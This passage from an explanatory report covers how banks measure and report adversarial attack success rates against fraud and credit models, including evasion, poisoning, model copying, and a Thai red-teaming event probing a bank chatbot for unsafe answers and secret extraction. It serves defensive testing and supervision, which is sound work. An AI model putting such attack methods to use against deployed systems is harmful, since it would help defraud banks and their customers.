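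The analysts' schedule made a large difference. Under Brazilian rules, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation any payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. With analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. Scheduling the same total hours to match the flow of payments cut this to 2%. The share of frauds that the model flags could be identical in both cases, so a red team that tested only the model would miss the difference.

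Blocking also depends on how many transfers a bank can review. Carminati and colleagues set each detector to flag the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, because they judged that bank staff could inspect about that many. A bank with fewer analysts would have to flag fewer transfers and would miss more thefts.

### False alarms for honest customers

The expression for expected loss covers only fraud, but a defence has costs of its own. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time or stops an honest customer's payment:

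total cost = expected fraud loss + (false alarms × cost of each) + cost of running the defence

Zeimarani and colleagues assume that wrongly blocking a payment does harm worth 50 Brazilian reais (R$50) plus 2% of the amount. For the average Pix payment of R$414, that is about R$58. The average accepted fraud claim was for R$1,975, so wrongly blocking about 34 average payments would cancel out the benefit of stopping one average fraud.

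Honest payments far outnumber frauds, so a low error rate is enough to reach that point. In 2025, about one Pix payment in 18,000 led to an accepted fraud claim. If banks blocked all these frauds but also 0.2% of honest payments, the harm to honest customers would slightly exceed the value of the frauds. This threshold depends on the assumed R$50, and it is higher if many frauds never reach the claims system.

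Defences against attacks can increase false positives. Paladini and colleagues trained their detectors on artificial frauds that imitated the attacker's methods. When the attacker had limited knowledge, this usually cut the amount stolen by 32% to 96% and sometimes stopped the attack completely. It also raised the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

Even before this change, only about 12% to 21% of the detectors' alerts were real frauds, because the researchers had tuned them to catch as many frauds as possible. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often anyone attacks. It could save a bank a great deal if attacks are frequent, but the bank has to pay for the extra alarms even if nobody attacks.

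### Attacks in stressed markets

Losses may also depend on the state of the economy. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) compares attacks on credit models in calm and stressed markets, using LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015. It classifies periods as calm or stressed using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate.

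Baviskar trained one model on about 166,000 loans from calm periods and another on about 101,000 from stressed periods. Both models combined many decision trees. Baviskar then attacked each with projected gradient descent on 2,000 test loans from its own period:

| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, no attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC, under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Loss of AUC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
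| Accuracy, no attack | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy, under attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |

AUC fell 1.97 times as much in the stressed periods. Baviskar concludes that credit models become more fragile under economic stress, and suggests that risk scores may then bunch around the approval threshold, where small changes can reverse a decision.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the market from the effect of the model. The two models learned from different loans, and the one for stressed periods had 39% fewer. Either could explain some or all of the gap. Attacking a single model on loans from both periods would have been a better test.

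The perfect AUC without an attack is a more serious problem. Nobody can predict defaults perfectly from loan applications, and the other LendingClub models discussed above had AUCs of roughly 0.71 to 0.90. The most likely explanation is that the data included something recorded after the loan began, such as money collected from a borrower who had stopped paying. If so, the attack mostly measured how easily someone could distort information that a real credit model would not have when assessing an application.

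Expected loss per loan also rose slightly more in calm periods than in stressed ones, although the abstract says that stress made the economic damage substantially worse. The results for missed defaults were mixed. When the models flagged the riskier half of the loans, the share of missed defaults rose by 4.1 points in stressed periods and 1.4 in calm ones. When they flagged only the riskiest tenth, it rose by 4.1 points in stressed periods and 4.3 in calm ones.

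Baviskar calculated "expected loss" from the model's predicted probability of default, the size of the loan and the share that the lender would fail to recover, so it is not a measure of the lender's actual losses. If a dishonest applicant's attack succeeded, expected loss would fall while actual losses rose. Expected loss tripled instead, which suggests that the attack mainly made good borrowers look risky. The accuracy figures support this. In the calm periods, accuracy fell by 40 points but only 17% of the loans defaulted, so more than half of the new errors must have been on loans that borrowers repaid.

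The attack also wasn't limited to features a borrower could change. Zeng and colleagues' unrestricted attack on LendingClub loans, which used the same limit on the size of changes and the same number of steps, left an average of only 3.7 valid successes. The 1.97 is therefore weak evidence that dishonest borrowers do more damage in a downturn. A lender could test the idea by attacking its own model on applications from both kinds of period, allowing only feasible changes, and adding up the unpaid balances of the bad loans the model then approves.

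## Using the rate as a performance indicator: targets, reporting and supervision

Once a bank knows how often attacks on its model succeed and roughly what they cost, it may track the rate every quarter and set a maximum for it. People whose bonuses or budgets depend on the rate then have a reason to change it, and they can often do so without making the model safer. A measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The bank can limit the damage by first settling what it wants the rate for, because different decisions need different tests.

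### Choosing a test for each decision

Suppose the bank in the running example retrains its model until it catches the 540 altered frauds that passed. To check that the flaw stays fixed, the bank can store those payments and resubmit them after every update. This test set should stay the same, and a sensible target is for zero frauds to pass, because even one that passes again is a sign that the flaw has returned. The set should also include similar honest payments, because otherwise a model that blocks every payment of that kind would pass the test. Each attack on a chatbot should be repeated many times, since its answers vary. A flaw that appears in one answer out of 100 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 repeats.

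Results on the stored payments don't predict how the model would handle new attacks, because its developers have seen all of those payments. To compare two versions of a model, the red team should run the same attack methods from scratch on both, then add new attacks that the developers don't know. Once the developers learn about a new attack, it belongs in the fixed set, and the red team needs another for the next comparison.

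Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and that researchers judge its robustness and accuracy together. If a new fraud model lowers the success rate from 60% to 45% but raises false alarms from 990 to 1,500, neither version is better on both measures, so the bank has to decide which it prefers.

The decision to put a model into use calls for the strongest attacker the bank can afford to imitate, including one who adapts to its defences. The bank can work out a maximum rate from the loss it is willing to bear. In the earlier example, fraudsters made 900 attempts a month and gained €200 from each success. Analysts stopped a sixth of the payments that passed the model, and the bank recovered a tenth of the remaining money. With a success rate of r:

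monthly loss = 900 × r × €200 × 5/6 × 9/10 = €135,000 × r

A bank that would accept a loss of €27,000 a month could therefore set the maximum at 20%. If it expects twice as many attempts, the maximum falls to 10%. It should also allow for sampling error. In a test of 900 attacks, at most 156 can succeed if the whole 95% confidence interval is to stay at or below 20%. Even then, the model has been tested only against this red team, and a better attack might push the rate above the limit.

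### Moving the rate without improving the model

The running example shows how easily the rate can change. Suppose that 300 of the 900 caught frauds scored barely above the threshold and that 270 of these passed after the attack, along with 270 of the other 600:

| What the bank or the red team does | Successes | Attacks counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all 900 attacks | 540 | 900 | 60% |
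| Attacks only the 300 easiest frauds | 270 | 300 | 90% |
| Attacks only the other 600 | 270 | 600 | 45% |
| Adds 600 near-copies of successful attacks | 1,140 | 1,500 | 76% |
| Adds 900 near-copies of failed attacks | 540 | 1,800 | 30% |
| Counts only payments that analysts also miss | 450 | 900 | 50% |
| Trains the model on these attacks, then resubmits them | 27 | 900 | 3% |

The model is the same in every row except the last, and the 27 successes in that row are invented. Training on the test attacks does change the model, but it may learn little beyond those attacks. This happened when Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a transformer on a single gradient attack.

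A stricter definition of success can be an improvement. The 50% rate, which also accounts for the analysts' work, is closer to what the bank will lose. But it is a mistake to present the resulting fall from 60% to 50% as progress. A bank that changes its definition can avoid this by calculating the rate under both definitions for at least one quarter.

A bank can also lower the score at which it flags a payment. Suppose the model then catches 950 unaltered frauds instead of 900, and the attack gets 360 of them through, so the success rate falls to 38%. In total, 410 frauds pass instead of 640. The bank stops more fraud, but the model is no better at telling fraud from honest payments. If false alarms rise from 990 to 4,950, the bank turns away about 17 more honest payments for each extra fraud it stops. A report that gives only the success rate leaves out these added false alarms.

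The simplest protection is to fix the cases, the attack budget and the definition of success in writing before the test. Somebody who works for neither the developers nor the red team should draw the cases. Reports should also give the number of distinct attack recipes, so that readers can spot a rate based on copies of the same recipe.

### Should the red team want a high rate or a low one?

Rewarding a red team for a high success rate encourages it to pick easy frauds, assume an unrealistically powerful attacker and reuse one recipe that works, while rewarding a low rate encourages it to attack badly. Rewarding low rates is more dangerous, because a weak attack can produce the same low rate as a strong model, whereas an unrealistic attack at least leaves successes that someone can inspect.

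Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, a blog post updated in February 2026, describes a red team that instead measures how quickly defenders respond. The team breaks into Adobe's own networks and does not specialise in machine-learning models. It chose this measure because it found that counting operations or vulnerabilities did little to show whether defences were improving. Time to detection runs from an action that should trigger an alert until the defenders receive one. Time to containment runs from the alert until they stop the attacker from acting further, and time to eviction ends when they have removed every foothold.

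Adobe also rates the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, based on factors such as the skill, tools and time it takes. Without this rating, the defenders would look faster in a quarter with easy attacks than in one with hard attacks.

Response times would add useful information about fraud models too. The learning attack by Lunghi and colleagues seldom succeeded at first, so a bank that noticed the campaign after 300 payments would have lost very little. The success rate over 4,000 payments would not reflect this, because it is calculated as if nobody intervenes.

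Adobe does not publish figures showing that its measures improved its security, and the measures can also be gamed. A red team that wanted to please the defenders could make its attacks easy to notice. A bank could reduce the problem by rewarding its red team for weaknesses that another team can reproduce, and for clean results that an outside team confirms by attacking the same model under the same threat model. Pay and reporting lines also matter. The Federal Reserve and other regulators list misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a potential conflict of interest.

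### Testing the model or the whole system

A fraudster has to get past the whole bank, including its fixed rules, analysts and checks on new customers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris therefore argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies can manage the risk through the design of the system around the model, and do not need a model that itself resists attacks.

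Part of their case is a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model does equally well on attacked and ordinary inputs, and all errors cost the same. Then:

error rate of the ordinary model = (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

error rate of the robust model = 1 − A + z

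The two are equal when z = A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. Robust training often lowers accuracy by more than this 0.95 percentage points, and it takes more computing power.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal costs is unrealistic. An ordinary bad borrower may repay part of a loan, while a fraudster may move all of the money abroad. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as any other error, the same reasoning gives:

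z = k × p × A ÷ (1 − p + k × p)

With k = 10, the robust model can give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95, so an accuracy of 86.3% would be enough. The calculation therefore supports their advice only for companies where attacks are rare or cost the company little. They themselves consider a fraud model a more likely target than one that doesn't deal with customers.

Counting cases is clearer than comparing accuracy when fraud is rare. In the running example, 640 frauds pass after the attack. A more robust model that let only 200 pass would stop 440 more. If a missed fraud and a false alarm cost the same, that model would be worth using if it raised fewer than 440 extra false alarms. If one missed fraud costs as much as 34 false alarms, as in the estimate for average Pix payments, the limit rises to about 15,000.

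They also argue that successful attacks are hard to carry out in practice, citing research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. A bank should not rely on the 33% figure, because the attackers simulated by Carminati and colleagues and by Lunghi and colleagues did much better against some detectors without access to them.

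Their suggestions for the surrounding system are still useful. A company can make it harder to submit inputs, for example by requiring proof of identity, or add hand-written rules that are difficult to satisfy while also fooling the model. It can retrain often, so that an attack stops working before the attacker benefits. It can also have experts check a random sample of decisions to help estimate how many inputs are attacks. In eight case studies, Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful after a data theft, or when a company gives its model to users who can take it apart, as antivirus makers do.

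The main argument for measuring the model separately is that other controls can fail. In the running example, the success rate is 60% against the model and 50% against the bank as a whole. If the analysts fall behind, as they did in the Pix simulation when their shifts were badly timed, the bank's rate rises towards 60%. Raff and colleagues accept this argument for white-box attacks, describing a robust model as a second line of defence after a break-in.

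A bank also cannot estimate the system's rate by multiplying the rates of its parts, because alterations that get a fraud past one control may also get it past the next, as Fok and colleagues found with their two fraud models. If 60% of altered frauds pass the model and 20% of ordinary frauds pass a second control, the product is 12%, but the system's actual rate could be higher. To measure it, the bank has to send the altered payments through all its controls. It can then use the system's rate to estimate losses and the model's rate to see how much it depends on its other controls.

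### Ranking risks before testing

Few banks can test every kind of attack thoroughly. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a way to decide where to start. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about it and about one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Software then scores each attack on a standard list from 0 to 10. For an attack that someone can carry out only digitally, the score is:

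risk score = feasibility × published success rate × impact × 10

Feasibility depends on conditions such as whether the attacker can alter the training data or see the model's scores. If an essential condition is missing, the score is zero. Impact reflects how badly the attack would harm this particular system. For example, an evasion attack on a fraud model with a feasibility of 0.5, a published success rate of 0.8 and an impact of 0.9 scores 3.6. A poisoning attack with values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 1.1, so the bank would test evasion first.

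The success rate in this formula comes from research on other systems. FRAME searches a database of published attacks for similar cases and gives closer matches more weight. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the database, so close matches for a credit model may be scarce. A language model extracted the records, and the researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. The published rates also use different definitions and denominators, as described earlier, and are probably inflated because researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works.

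The paper's formula for impact is also wrong as printed, because it makes impact fall as the consequences become more severe, the opposite of what the text describes. Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems and report that its rankings, which are what matter for planning, agreed well with experts' judgement. But the scores are not probabilities, so a bank should not track a score of 3.6 as if it were a measured rate of 36%. Once the red team has tested an attack, the bank can replace the borrowed rate with its own.

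### What an evasion rate leaves untested

A ranking of this kind also draws attention to attacks that an evasion test does not cover. Each needs a measure of its own:

| Attack | What could happen to a fraud or credit model | A useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Undetected frauds enter the training data as honest payments | Rise in missed frauds after retraining |
| Model copying | An attacker builds a substitute on which to practise evasion | Share of decisions on which copy and original agree, by number of queries |
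| Data leakage | An attacker learns whether a person's record was in the training data | Correct guesses, compared with random guessing |

Vassilev and colleagues also include attacks that make a model slow or unusable. An attacker could flood a bank's analysts with false alarms until they miss real ones, which an evasion rate would not measure either.

Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic for most companies, or impractical if the attacker already knows everything about the system. They recommend digital signatures to reveal any tampering with stored data. Signatures would not help against the attack simulated by Paladini and colleagues, because the bank itself recorded the undetected thefts as genuine transfers. Frequent retraining can therefore shorten the time an evasion attack works while giving a patient thief more chances to influence the model. A bank that retrains often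 should test for both evasion and poisoning.

### What the rules required in December 2026

Neither the US guidance on model risk, nor Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, nor NIST's taxonomy of attacks sets a maximum attack success rate or requires a bank to report the rate.

The guidance SR 11-7 shaped model risk management in the United States from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers testing and validation in general terms but includes no adversarial test, and it leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), published by one of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), confirms that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory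 criticism". However, a footnote in the Federal Reserve's version still allows for action against unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management, so a bank that ignored a known high adversarial success rate might face such action.

The guidance applies to fraud classifiers and credit models but not to generative AI, so it does not cover a language-model assistant. It also excludes simple fixed rules, though these can be an important part of a bank's defence. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

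The EU's rules are binding but no more specific about numbers. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Their providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare an attack success rate. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It also provides for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

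These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, so the duties for this group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. A private lender's model already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

The running example would fall outside Article 15. A presentation from the Bank of Finland lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Credit scoring is included because, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), scores determine people's access to money and essential services and can perpetuate discrimination. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The classification therefore depends on the harm to applicants and has little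 to do with which model criminals are more likely to attack.

More detailed European criteria may follow. In May, DIN (2026), Germany's standards institute, published a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems and took comments until mid-July. DIN says the standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate.

In NIST's voluntary taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. They see value in adversarial testing before a system goes live, since it can make attacks too much effort for some attackers, but warn that high-stakes uses may also need other measures.

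Bangkokbiznews' *ETDA เปิดฉาก 'AI Red Teaming' ครั้งแรกของไทย* (2026) reported in July that Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency and its partners had held the country's first national AI red-teaming event. They started with finance because banks were adopting language models quickly. Some contestants talked to a simulated bank's chatbot to look for unsafe or unethical behaviour, while others tried to extract secrets from it. The organisers want to use the results to develop a model standard for assessing AI risk.

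### A sample report

Until a regulator prescribes a format, a bank has to design its own. The report below shows such a format for the running example. The attacker's abilities, the dates and the loss assumptions are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Card-fraud model, version 4; tested 1 December 2026 |
| Purpose of the test | To decide whether to keep the model in use |
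| Attacker's goal | To get a fraudulent payment approved |
| Attacker's knowledge | General methods of fraud detection and a substitute model; no access to the bank's model |
| Permitted changes | Amount, time and merchant, within valid values |
| Attack budget | One altered version of each fraud, submitted once |
| Cases | The 900 frauds, out of 1,000, that the model caught before the attack |
| Successes against the model | 540 of 900 (60%); all 540 were valid payments |
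| 95% confidence interval | 57% to 63%, if the attacks were independent |
| Successes against the whole bank | 450 of 900 (50%), after analysts stopped 90 payments |
| Baseline: no attack | 100 of all 1,000 frauds passed (10%) |
| Baseline: random changes | 90 of the 900 caught frauds passed (10%) |
| Recall | 90% before the attack, 36% after it |
| False alarms | 990 of 99,000 honest payments (1%) |
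| Estimated loss | €81,000 a month, assuming 900 attempts, €200 per success and recovery of a tenth of the money |
| Not tested | Attacks adapted to the bank's own model, poisoning, model copying, data leakage |
| Next test | After any change to the model or its threshold, and no later than 1 March 2027 |
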